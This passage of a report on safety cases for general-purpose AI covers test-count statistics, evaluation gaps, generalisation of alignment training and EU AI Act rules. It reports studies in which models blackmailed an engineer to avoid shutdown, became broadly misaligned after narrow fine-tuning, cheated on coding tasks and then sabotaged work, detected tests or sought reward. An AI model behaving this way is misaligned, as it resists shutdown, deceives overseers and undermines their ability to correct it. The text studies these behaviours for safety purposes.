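When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation becomes −np ≈ −3, and therefore

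p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the tool's failure rate is still about 1%. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 tests without a failure. If they find one failure, they need about 474,000 tests in total to reach the same bound.

If a model has 1,000 separate uses and testers want this assurance for each, they have to multiply the number by 1,000.

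| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests for one use | Clean tests for 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000** | 3,000 | 3 million |
| **1 in 100,000** | 300,000 | 300 million |
| **1 in 1 million** | 3 million | 3 billion |

The last row is realistic for some industries. According to McDermid and colleagues, traditional safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million operations or hours.

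If a person needs one minute to judge each answer, 300,000 tests take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Testing 1,000 uses takes 2,500 working years. Even then, some unsafe uses would pass by luck. If the model failed slightly more often than 1 in 100,000 times in all 1,000 uses, about 50 uses would still pass all 300,000 tests. To keep the chance of even one such use passing below 5%, each use would need about 990,000 tests without a failure, or 990 million in total.

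Testers could save a lot of work by pooling tests across uses. If they spread 300,000 tests evenly over 1,000 equally common uses and find no failures, the average failure rate is probably below 1 in 100,000. But each use has had only 300 tests, so any one of them could still fail in 1% of cases. If one use fails that often and the other 999 never fail, the average is exactly 1 in 100,000. That average may be good enough for a provider that wants to estimate its total number of failures, but it doesn't help a hospital that depends on the failing use.

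### Why other industries need fewer tests

Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft engines, which engineers make safer through decisions at every stage of development. Tests, such as simulated bird strikes, provide only part of the evidence that an engine is safe, and much of the rest comes from knowledge of the materials and the design. Aircraft makers do not establish safety by flying each new design until the statistics look good.

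The developer of a language model has less of this knowledge. As Khlaaf explains, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. The safety case therefore has to rely more on tests.

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to combine safeguards. Suppose a tool gives a dangerous answer in 1 of 1,000 cases, and a separate checker misses 1 in 1,000 of these. If their failures are independent, a dangerous answer gets through once in a million cases. Testers could support each rate with 3,000 failure-free tests, far fewer than the 3 million they would need to support the combined rate by testing the whole system. The checker's tests would have to use dangerous answers, since those are the only ones it can miss.

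The difficulty is that the checker may not fail independently of the tool. If the checker is another language model, it may have learnt from the same data and make the same mistakes. McDermid and colleagues warn about this kind of shared failure, especially when developers use one AI model to guard another. If shared flaws cause the checker to miss half of the tool's dangerous answers, a dangerous answer gets through once in 2,000 cases. The developer also has to repeat the argument for other uses, because a checker that catches wrong drug doses may not catch errors about employment law.

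### Tests that resemble real use

The 3/n rule works only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases the tool will be used on. A hospital can come close to this by testing an X-ray model on every patient who arrives over several months. The result should remain useful as long as the patients, scanners and implants stay much the same.

Chatbot testers have no complete list of future requests to sample from. They can use old conversations, which only represent what people asked before, or write their own questions, which are limited to what the testers thought of. Asking the same question in 1,000 slightly different ways does not help much, because the answers are not independent.

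Suppose that 99% of future requests resemble the ones in the tests, and that 300,000 clean tests have shown a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 for these. The other 1% are new, and the chatbot fails in 10% of them. The overall failure rate could then be

(0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.10) ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. This is 100 times the rate that the tests seemed to establish. Another million tests on familiar requests would hardly change the result, because nearly all of the failures come from the new ones.

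The international reports describe similar problems but do not treat them as proof that a safety case is impossible. According to Dobbe, the 2025 report listed the unusually broad range of uses and settings as one reason the risks from general-purpose AI are hard to manage. It also found that existing assessments often miss hazards, and may overestimate or underestimate risks, because test conditions differ from the real world.

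In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the difference between test results and real-world usefulness or risk an "evaluation gap". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) summarises three of the problems behind it: tests are too narrow, they differ from real conditions, and some of their questions may have been in the model's training data. Tests may also leave out the tools and permissions that the model will have in use, so a chatbot that passed every test of writing emails may behave differently once it can send them.

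The gap can make a model look either more or less capable than it is. Bengio and colleagues find that benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful models are in practice. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Even a random sample of real requests might mislead testers if the model could tell it was being tested.

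### Wide use as evidence

Defenders of general-purpose models can reply that public use provides as many tests as a safety case could need. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each made one request a week to the same model, the model would receive 300 million requests in about three days. Because these requests would come from real use, nobody would have to guess what people might ask.

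This is the strongest practical reply to the arithmetic, but a request counts as a trial without failure only if somebody would have noticed a failure. A patient who receives false reassurance about an X-ray may not discover the mistake for months, and may never connect it with the chatbot. The 2025 report found many known cases of harm from unreliable AI, but limited evidence of how common each type of failure is.

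If people report only a fraction d of failures, the bound after n uses without a report rises from 3/n to about 3/(d × n). For example, if people report one failure in 1,000, the provider would need 300 million uses without a report, instead of 300,000, to reach a bound of 1 in 100,000 per use.

Popular uses might reach that number quickly, but rare ones would not. If one request in 10 million concerns a particular drug interaction, 700 million requests a week include only 70 about it. Even with perfect reporting, reaching 300,000 would take 82 years.

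By then the provider would have replaced the model many times, and it cannot simply add together the trial records of five different models. Strictly, the old trials don't count towards a new version, because they tested a different model. Discarding them is too strict after a small update, since most of the old behaviour probably remains, but the provider needs some evidence that it does.

A provider can also have experts check a random sample of conversations, which finds failures that users did not report. This again adds the cost of checking, and experts cannot always tell from a conversation what happened afterwards. For instance, they may see that a chatbot called a shadow on an X-ray harmless without knowing whether it was. Wide use still gives the best picture of what people ask, and it can reveal uses that no tester thought of. Its main drawback is that the public bears the risk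 before the evidence exists.

### Claims limited to catastrophes

A developer might also reply by arguing only that its model will not cause a catastrophe, without promising anything about ordinary mistakes. Feakins and colleagues find that most safety-case research on advanced AI focuses on catastrophes. One influential proposal defines a catastrophe as an event that causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

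This avoids the need to list every use. McDermid and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind framework that concentrates on four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, model autonomy and the use of AI to speed up AI research. A developer can examine four areas much more thoroughly than 1,000 uses. If it can show that the model cannot cause a disaster, that conclusion holds whatever people use the model for.

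The developer has to argue from the model's abilities or safeguards, because a record of clean operation could never be long enough. Buhl and colleagues give an example in which the limit is a yearly chance of one in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, it would take 30 million years of clean operation to show from the record alone that the model meets that limit.

A safety case of this kind can succeed while a great deal of harm continues. Suppose a chatbot has 700 million users, and each year one in 100,000 of them dies after false medical reassurance. None of those 7,000 deaths would count under that example, because they would happen separately and the example covers only events with at least 1,000 deaths.

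Feakins and colleagues raise the same difficulty about faults in a model's goals. They ask whether a model's pursuit of something slightly different from what its developers intended becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. They also mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which could amplify prejudice or cause psychological harm without leading to a catastrophe.

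A limited claim is still better than a broad one without evidence. The problem comes when a company shortens "unlikely to cause a catastrophe" to "safe". A hospital might then take the safety case as a reason to trust the model with X-rays, a use that the case doesn't cover.

### Evidence from similar uses

The figure of 300 million tests assumes that each use is completely separate, which is too pessimistic. A model that translates hotel reviews accurately will probably translate restaurant reviews accurately. If testers could sort the 1,000 uses into 20 groups, and all the uses in a group had the same failure rate, they would need 300,000 tests per group, or 6 million in total.

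El-Mhamdi and colleagues present Stein's paradox, a statistical result that supports sharing evidence, as an argument against their own position. The paradox is that, when there are three or more quantities to estimate, a method that combines the data can give a smaller expected total error than estimating each quantity from its own data, even if the quantities are unrelated.

But the result concerns the total error, and the estimate for any one quantity may get worse. This matters for safety because the unusual use may be the dangerous one. Suppose a model has ten equally common translation uses. Nine fail in 1 of 100,000 cases, but the tenth, translating medicine labels, fails in 1 of 1,000. The average is about 1 in 9,200. Using that average for medicine labels would underestimate their failure rate by a factor of about nine.

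Engineers have trouble covering an open range of uses even for ordinary machine parts. A car industry standard lets a supplier analyse a part before knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a flat electric motor. One car might have a motor at every wheel, and another might have a single motor on the rear axle. They found it harder to analyse all the possible arrangements than one actual design, and a language model can be used in far more ways than a motor.

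It is also hard to tell which uses of a language model are similar. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current systems as "jagged" because the systems can do some difficult tasks but fail at others that seem simpler. Two tasks that look alike to a person may therefore have very different failure rates.

A developer can test its groups of uses by leaving one use out, predicting its failure rate from the others, and then measuring it. If the predictions are right for many uses, relying on them for an untested use becomes more reasonable. This works well for failures that are common enough to count. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, checking the prediction for one use takes about as many tests as the developer had hoped to avoid by predicting it.

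## The argument that breadth can make a model behave more safely

Testers could run fewer tests if they knew why a model behaves well in one use and could expect the same cause to work in others. Some alignment researchers think broad training provides such a cause. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including contracts, apologies, medical notes and arguments about right and wrong. It can draw on this to work out what somebody wants and which ways of getting it would be unacceptable.

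Good behaviour taught to a general-purpose model in one task may hold in tasks nobody tested, if the model carries its understanding of what people want from task to task. Suppose a hospital wants software to shorten its queue for MRI scans. A program built only to reduce the length of the queue might cancel the appointment of every patient who is slow to confirm, since nothing in its instructions would forbid it. A language model given the same task would probably recognise that the hospital wants to scan those patients, even without a rule about cancellations.

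### Judgement and rules

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, relies on this idea in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the values and character the company wants its general-access models to have. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on giving significant help with a biological attack, but most of it explains what the model should weigh and why.

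Askell and colleagues give two reasons for preferring judgement to a long list of rules. One is that Claude is highly capable, so Anthropic wants to trust its judgement as people trust that of experienced professionals, without a rigid checklist. The other is that judgement, combined with a few well-explained rules, tends to carry over better to new situations. They think that teaching a model even a narrow habit often changes how it sees itself more broadly. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. It might then also become evasive about tax or medicine, which the rule didn't cover.

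Askell and colleagues accept that rules have advantages, and they favour firm rules where mistakes would be severe enough to make predictability critical. People can predict what a rule-following model will do, recognise a violation more easily and worry less that somebody will talk the model out of following its rules. These advantages matter a great deal in a safety case. For example, a simple program can check whether a model ever recommends more than the maximum dose of a drug, but it takes a doctor to check whether the model used good judgement about the dose.

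They also don't assume that the training works. Claude should generally prioritize supporting human oversight over its other ethical principles, because any version of Claude might have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to correct.

### How far good behaviour has to spread

For breadth to make a model safer, good behaviour has to spread across tasks about as widely as ability does. Suppose a model can do 1,000 kinds of task and behaves well in 950 of them. In the other 50, it is competent enough to do damage but not reliably restrained. If its successor can do 2,000 and behaves well in 1,900, the well-behaved share is still 95%, but the number of exceptions has doubled to 100. The X-ray model from earlier examples has learned nothing about human norms, but it can only label films, so it has few ways to violate them.

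Good behaviour in this sense also concerns what a model is inclined to do, such as whether it deceives people or sabotages their work, and not how accurate it is. An honest chatbot can still mistake a tumour for a harmless shadow, and its honesty helps the patient only if the chatbot can tell that it is unsure.

### Teaching a model to give advice

In 2025, Anthropic found a case in which its models' abilities had generalised further than their good behaviour. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats with a user, whereas the tests required the model to act on its own with tools such as email. They think the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as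 AIs often do in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained copies of Sonnet 4 in different ways and gave them three tests in which a model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal. Training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI chooses not to do these things had surprisingly little effect. The results were much better when the AI in the training examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations, even though it made the same choice in both sets of examples.

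In the most efficient training data, the user rather than the AI faced the ethical dilemma. The user described it, for example a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | None | 22% |
| **Similar scenarios in which the AI resists** | 30 million tokens | 15% |
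| **Similar scenarios with ethical reasoning** | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| **More scenarios with ethical reasoning** | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| **Advice to users with dilemmas** | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests. It also carried over better to a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think that training on cases like the test corrects one symptom without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without this training.

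Training on a test also makes the test weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. After such training, a low rate of blackmail mostly shows that the model has learned about blackmail scenarios.

The benefit of the training depended on the quality of the advice. An AI model wrote the advice by drafting each answer and then revising it to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the revision, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

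Training on material even less like the tests also had some success. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats helped a little, although the model never needed the tools. The benefits of the different methods added up and lasted through further training aimed at harmlessness.

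These results support the optimistic case, but the advice and the tests were more alike than they first appear. They differed in format and in who faced the dilemma, but both concerned the temptation to reach a goal by improper means. A model that learns to resist that temptation has not necessarily learned to be tactful with a grieving customer or careful with a drug chart. Kutasov and colleagues mostly tested small and medium-sized Claude models, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

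### Where the effect faded

OpenAI tried a related method and got weaker results. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), its researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

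On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copy trained on good AIs did best and the copy trained on bad AIs did worst. On more realistic chats, those two copies scored about the same in all but two evaluations. The copy trained on good AIs behaved better in a blackmail test, while the copy trained on bad AIs scored higher on concern for people's long-term wellbeing in 12 fields, such as health and law. When the models acted as agents, for instance on impossible coding tasks where they could cheat, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

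OpenAI also found that after training on either set of documents, the model behaved at least as well in chats as the copy trained without them. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that reading about misbehaving AIs may make the subject more prominent to a model and help it learn good behaviour later.

The two companies' experiments differed in the training that followed the documents. Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the benefits survived further training in harmlessness, which encourages the same behavior. OpenAI next trained its model on mathematics and coding, where nothing reinforced that behavior. A provider therefore can't assume that good habits will survive long training in other skills, and needs to test the finished model.

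Rewarding good behaviour directly may work better than training on documents. In another OpenAI project, researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios, and it improved on several alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, using their own training data. The model improved in subject areas that the training had left out, and it became better at resisting instructions to adopt a harmful persona. They got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

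What a model learns from good examples can also depend on what it read before them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents that discussed how an AI should behave, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. The examples alone would therefore not be enough for an auditor to establish what a model had learned from them.

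Lindsey (2026) works at Anthropic, on a team that studies what happens inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on advice, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and highlighted the ones that carried over best. Their work shows that wide transfer can happen, but Lindsey's remark suggests that providers should not expect it by default.

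### Bad behaviour can spread too

If a narrow lesson can improve a model's behaviour in general, another narrow lesson might make it worse. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave harmful advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

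In a comparison experiment, the code had the same security holes, but the user had asked for them for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the bad code alone was not enough to cause the change. The original model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write such code, much as Askell and colleagues fear that a self-protective rule could teach Claude that it is self-protective.

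The same thing can happen without anyone choosing bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and also became more likely to sabotage work and to pretend to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training with chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

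These findings make it less likely that a fault learned in one task stays confined to that task. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes a general model on its own records may unintentionally change how the model behaves in other tasks. If the records contain many cases of staff covering up mistakes, the model might learn to cover up its own. The supplier would need to repeat the important safety tests after fine-tuning, even if the original provider's model had passed them all.

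### What varied training rewards

Kutasov and colleagues recommend varied safety training, but variety may also encourage an undesirable strategy. The concern comes from reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

A habit can spread in this process without causing success, as long as it often accompanies success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the effect with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If the habit itself does not change from one round to the next, a simple form of the equation is

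change in how common the habit is = covariance of reward and habit ÷ average reward.

The covariance is positive if attempts with the habit tend to score higher. Suppose half of a model's attempts include a polite apology, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the rest, perhaps because the model apologises more on easy tasks. The average reward is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.30 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05. If training favours attempts in proportion to their reward, the share with an apology rises by 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10, from 50% to 60%, even though nobody intended it to.

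*Trait Hitchhiking* also tests the equation on features of a model's internal activity during training on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with success was associated with whether it became stronger or weaker, though the size and course of the change varied.

How common a habit is at the start matters as well. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the push that a behaviour gets from each batch of attempts is proportional to

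share of attempts that show it × average advantage of those attempts.

A behaviour that appears in 20% of attempts is reinforced 20 times as strongly as one that appears in 1%, if both have the same advantage. This is a reason to teach good behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. The report found that a model's behaviour before this stage helps to predict its later behaviour, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change a lot. Predictions improved when they also accounted for how strongly the reward favoured each behaviour.

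Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Suppose a developer has enough computing for 10,000 training attempts. If it spreads them evenly over ten kinds of task, the model has 1,000 attempts in which to practise a trick that works on only one kind. With 1,000 kinds of task, the model has only ten. In both cases, it has all 10,000 attempts in which to practise a strategy that works on every task.

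One such strategy is to work out what the user wants and do it well. Another is to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Both score well as long as the grader rewards what users want, so variety alone does not favour helping the user. But suppose the grader gives a bad result the higher score in 2% of the tasks, for instance because a program passes its tests by cheating. A model that always tries to help the user loses the reward in 200 of the 10,000 attempts, while a model that seeks reward loses none. Varied training would then reinforce reward-seeking, and the developer could reduce the problem by improving the graders.

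A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis, that sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if an AI model rarely reasons this way at first. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training would need to be.

Experiments on real models have given mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader's criteria conflicted with what its users or developers wanted. Later versions followed the grader's criteria more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so both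 results may be right. Both experiments compared earlier and later versions of a model, so they tested the effect of more training but not of more varied training.

### General and specialised models on one test

In *MedSafetyBench* (2024), Han and colleagues gave harmful medical requests to several medical language models and to general ones. The medical models complied more often. Safety training, rather than breadth, may explain the difference, because the general models had been through it and the medical models largely had not.

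In a fairer experiment, researchers would give two copies of one model the same safety training, specialise one copy in medicine, and then test both with the same requests. They would also need to decide whether to count tasks that the specialised copy can't do. A model that only reads X-rays, for example, would pass every blackmail test because it can't write. Those results would be good evidence that the model is safe, but they wouldn't show how broad training affects behaviour.

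### When evidence from one use counts for another

A provider that wants evidence from one use to count for another has to say what should carry over. Suppose its model, when doing legal research, reports that it cannot find a suitable case instead of inventing one. The provider could plausibly claim that the model will also report that a dose is missing from a patient's notes, because both tasks require it to point out missing information. But the legal results are no evidence that the model can read a drug chart, so a hospital would have to test that separately.

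The provider can then check the claim on uses that its training and earlier tests left out, ideally chosen by somebody who did not train the model. Testing more uses matters more here than asking more questions about each one. If good behaviour carries over in all of 20 randomly chosen uses, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails to carry over in fewer than about 14% of uses. Lowering that figure to 5% takes about 60 uses without a failure. The calculation is the same as for clean test runs, except that it counts whole uses instead of single cases, and it assumes that testers have a list of uses to draw from at random.

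The tests must also match the setting in which the model will be used. Claude 4's safety training was broadly sufficient for chats but not for work with tools, so good behaviour in chats is weak evidence about an agent that can send emails. The tests should cover the finished product, after any fine-tuning, and the provider should keep them out of the training data.

Models can sometimes recognise a test, so researchers check their written reasoning for signs of this. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A safety case that relies on written reasoning therefore needs some evidence that the writing reveals the reasoning that matters, or another method, such as examining the model's internal activity.

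Even when training transfers successfully, the remaining failure rate has to be estimated. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 gives a model as strong an incentive to misbehave as the blackmail tests did. If the model misbehaves in 1% of those conversations, as Sonnet 4 did in the tests after training on advice, it would misbehave in one conversation in a million overall. At the original rate of 22%, it would do so in 22 in a million. The improvement is large, but the final figure also depends on how often such situations arise, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

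Bad behaviour in one use should count for more than good behaviour does as evidence about other uses. If a model hides its mistakes in programming work, a hospital has reason to test whether it does the same in discharge letters before using the model to write them. If the fault turns out to be confined to programming, the hospital has wasted a few days of testing. But if the hospital wrongly assumes that a model that is honest in programming will also be honest in letters, a patient may take the wrong dose.

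## Whether a provider can exclude dangerous uses by saying so

A provider that cannot show its model is safe for a particular use can forbid that use instead. The maker of a chatbot might test it thoroughly on writing and programming, then ban its use for screening job applicants in the terms of service. The safety case no longer has to cover recruitment if customers obey the ban. If they ignore it, applicants face the same risk as before, and the terms mainly affect who is held responsible for any harm.

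### The exemption in the Council's draft

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act tied its strict duties to a system's intended purpose, so it largely missed systems that had no particular purpose. The Council of the European Union tried to close this gap in its draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which it adopted on 6 December 2022. Under Article 4b, a general-purpose system would have had to meet requirements for high-risk systems if customers might put it to a high-risk use. Where those requirements mentioned a system's intended purpose, Article 4b substituted its possible high-risk uses. The Commission would have had 18 months from the law's entry into force to adapt the requirements.

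Under Article 4c, Article 4b would not apply if the provider had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information supplied with the system. The exclusion had to be made in good faith, and it would fail if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detected or heard about misuse also had to take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent more.

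The condition about expected misuse could have made the exemption either useless or very generous. Any company with a popular chatbot knows that some customers will ignore its terms. If that knowledge had counted as sufficient reason to expect misuse, no such company could have used the exemption. If regulators had instead required evidence about particular customers, companies would have had a motive not to look for it.

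Bitkom, a German digital industry association, opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act, but suggested changes in case the Council's approach survived. Its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) proposed that the exclusion fail only if the supplier promoted its system for high-risk uses. A supplier could then expect widespread misuse and keep the exemption, as long as it did not advertise those uses. It would still have to act on misuse it learned of, for example by sending the customer a notice. If an authority asked, it might also have to block the customer, if technically possible.

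Bitkom also proposed that a supplier could permit a named customer to adopt a specific high-risk use if the customer agreed in writing to take on the legal duties. The supplier would then have to give the customer the information it needed. This is more useful than a plain prohibition because an employer that wants to screen applicants could do so lawfully, and the supplier would know who was doing it.

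### The objections

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, asked lawmakers to delete Article 4c. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) warned that developers could "relinquish responsibility using a standard legal disclaimer", and that the duties would then fall on smaller firms without the resources and access to deal with all the risks.

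Brakel and Uuk (2023) made the same objection for the Future of Life Institute in *FLI Position Paper*, calling the exemption a loophole that a provider could use even if it was fully aware that its system posed a significant risk. That overstates what the draft allowed, because a provider with good reason to expect misuse could not rely on the exclusion. But a regulator would have had to show what the provider had reason to expect, and the provider would have held most of the evidence.

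Brakel and Uuk also proposed that providers enforce their terms of service through "know your customer" checks, like those banks carry out. A provider would ask each business customer how it planned to use and modify the system, then check regularly that the answers were still true. If a check revealed a risk, the provider could ask the customer to change its practice, or restrict or withdraw access. Brakel and Uuk wanted to limit the checks to what was necessary, so that providers could not use them to learn competitors' secrets.

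These checks would suit a firm that builds a recruitment product on somebody else's model. They would be less effective with a manager who opens an ordinary chatbot account, says it is for general office work and later pastes in a pile of job applications.

### What the final Act kept

The European Parliament preferred to regulate the underlying models directly, before anyone built them into a system. It also put the requirements in the law itself, whereas the Council of the European Union had left the Commission to adjust them later. Under the final Act, a provider cannot avoid the chapter on general-purpose models by forbidding high-risk uses. The Act drops Article 4c's general exemption but keeps a narrower version in Article 25, under which a provider that clearly forbids others to turn its system into a high-risk one need not help them comply.

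Under Article 25, a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company also takes them over if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies such a system so that it remains high-risk. For general-purpose systems, the rule about a new purpose matters most, and applying it requires knowing the system's purpose before the change. For a chatbot, that purpose depends on how much weight regulators give to the provider's own description.

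### Paragraph 12

The Act takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's own documents. Read literally, this would mean that a chatbot is not intended for recruitment if its provider never mentions recruitment. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines is stricter for general-purpose systems and others with several purposes. If the provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. The system would then be high-risk, particularly if those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given its capabilities.

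Silence therefore counts against the provider of a general-purpose system, but a disclaimer may not help either. The European Commission would disregard an exclusion in the terms of service if the provider's examples, product positioning or overall presentation promoted the excluded use. It wants any limit to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, including contracts, usage policies and advertisements.

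Providers would apply this test to their own systems, supervised by national authorities. They could also challenge the test itself. The Act defines foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, and a provider could argue that paragraph 12 counts some of that misuse as intended because it treats foreseeable uses as intended. The Commission can reply that a company that markets a product for every use has stated that it intends every use. This reply is reasonable if the advertising does promise everything, but it is weaker if the provider has said very little about what the product is for.

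### A chatbot for "any task"

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot for "any task", but its terms forbid customers to use it to screen job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The advertisement presents the chatbot as broadly applicable, and the exclusion is not consistent with that claim, so the chatbot would be high-risk under paragraph 12.

Deleting the slogan would not be enough, because the terms exclude only one of the listed uses. The list also includes scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. If the company says nothing about these uses and still presents the chatbot as a general assistant, the chatbot could be high-risk because of them. The table compares four versions of the product.

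| What the company does | Likely result under paragraph 12 | Will the chatbot rank applicants if asked? |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertises "any task" and forbids only applicant screening** | High-risk | Yes |
| **Advertises "any task" and forbids every high-risk use in its terms** | Probably high-risk, because the advertisement contradicts the terms | Yes |
| **Advertises writing and programming, and excludes every high-risk use in all its materials** | Probably not high-risk | Yes |
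| **Does the same, and also blocks requests to rank applicants** | Probably not high-risk | Only when the block fails |

The last two versions probably have the same legal status, but applicants are much safer with the one that blocks requests. The test in paragraph 12 is whether the provider's documents agree with one another, and it does not expressly require the software to refuse anything. However, a provider whose chatbot readily ranked applicants might find it harder to persuade an authority that the exclusion was genuine.

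The classification also determines whether an employer who breaks the terms takes on a provider's duties under Article 25 or remains a deployer. An employer cannot tell which applies from the terms alone, because the answer also depends on how the provider advertises the product. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### The industry's objection to paragraph 12

*General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* describes large model providers' argument against paragraph 12. They say the paragraph would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, since such a model can do nearly anything, and would leave the Act's separate category for these models with no purpose. The author, abeldantas, represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission technical advice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft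 and Amazon also have seats on the forum.

In reply, abeldantas points out that paragraph 12 makes a capable system high-risk only if the provider also presents it as suitable for everything and fails to exclude the high-risk uses. That leaves a provider with three options: meet the high-risk duties only where they apply, accept them for the entire product, or sell a version that actually keeps customers away from those uses. abeldantas adds that providers cannot claim to be unable to constrain their models, because they already train them to refuse to give instructions for making bombs and biological weapons.

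This is a good answer to the claim that paragraph 12 abolishes the general-purpose category. The comparison with weapons is less convincing. A request for a bomb recipe is usually recognisable from its text, but an employer can rank job applicants without mentioning hiring, by asking the chatbot to summarise 50 documents and put the people with the most relevant experience first. A job applicant who wants advice on her own CV sends the same kind of document. A filter strict enough to stop most employers would also block many applicants and careers advisers.

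The rule may also be milder than either side suggests. As the third row of the table shows, a provider might avoid the high-risk category by rewriting its advertisements and instructions, without changing the model. It would lose some customers who wanted a tool for everything, but that would cost far less than a full set of risk controls.

### A draft guideline and a postponed law

The European Commission published the draft guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026 and had apparently not published a final version by early December. A final version would be non-binding, as the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are.

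The rules that paragraph 12 would trigger are not yet in force either. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the law in June.

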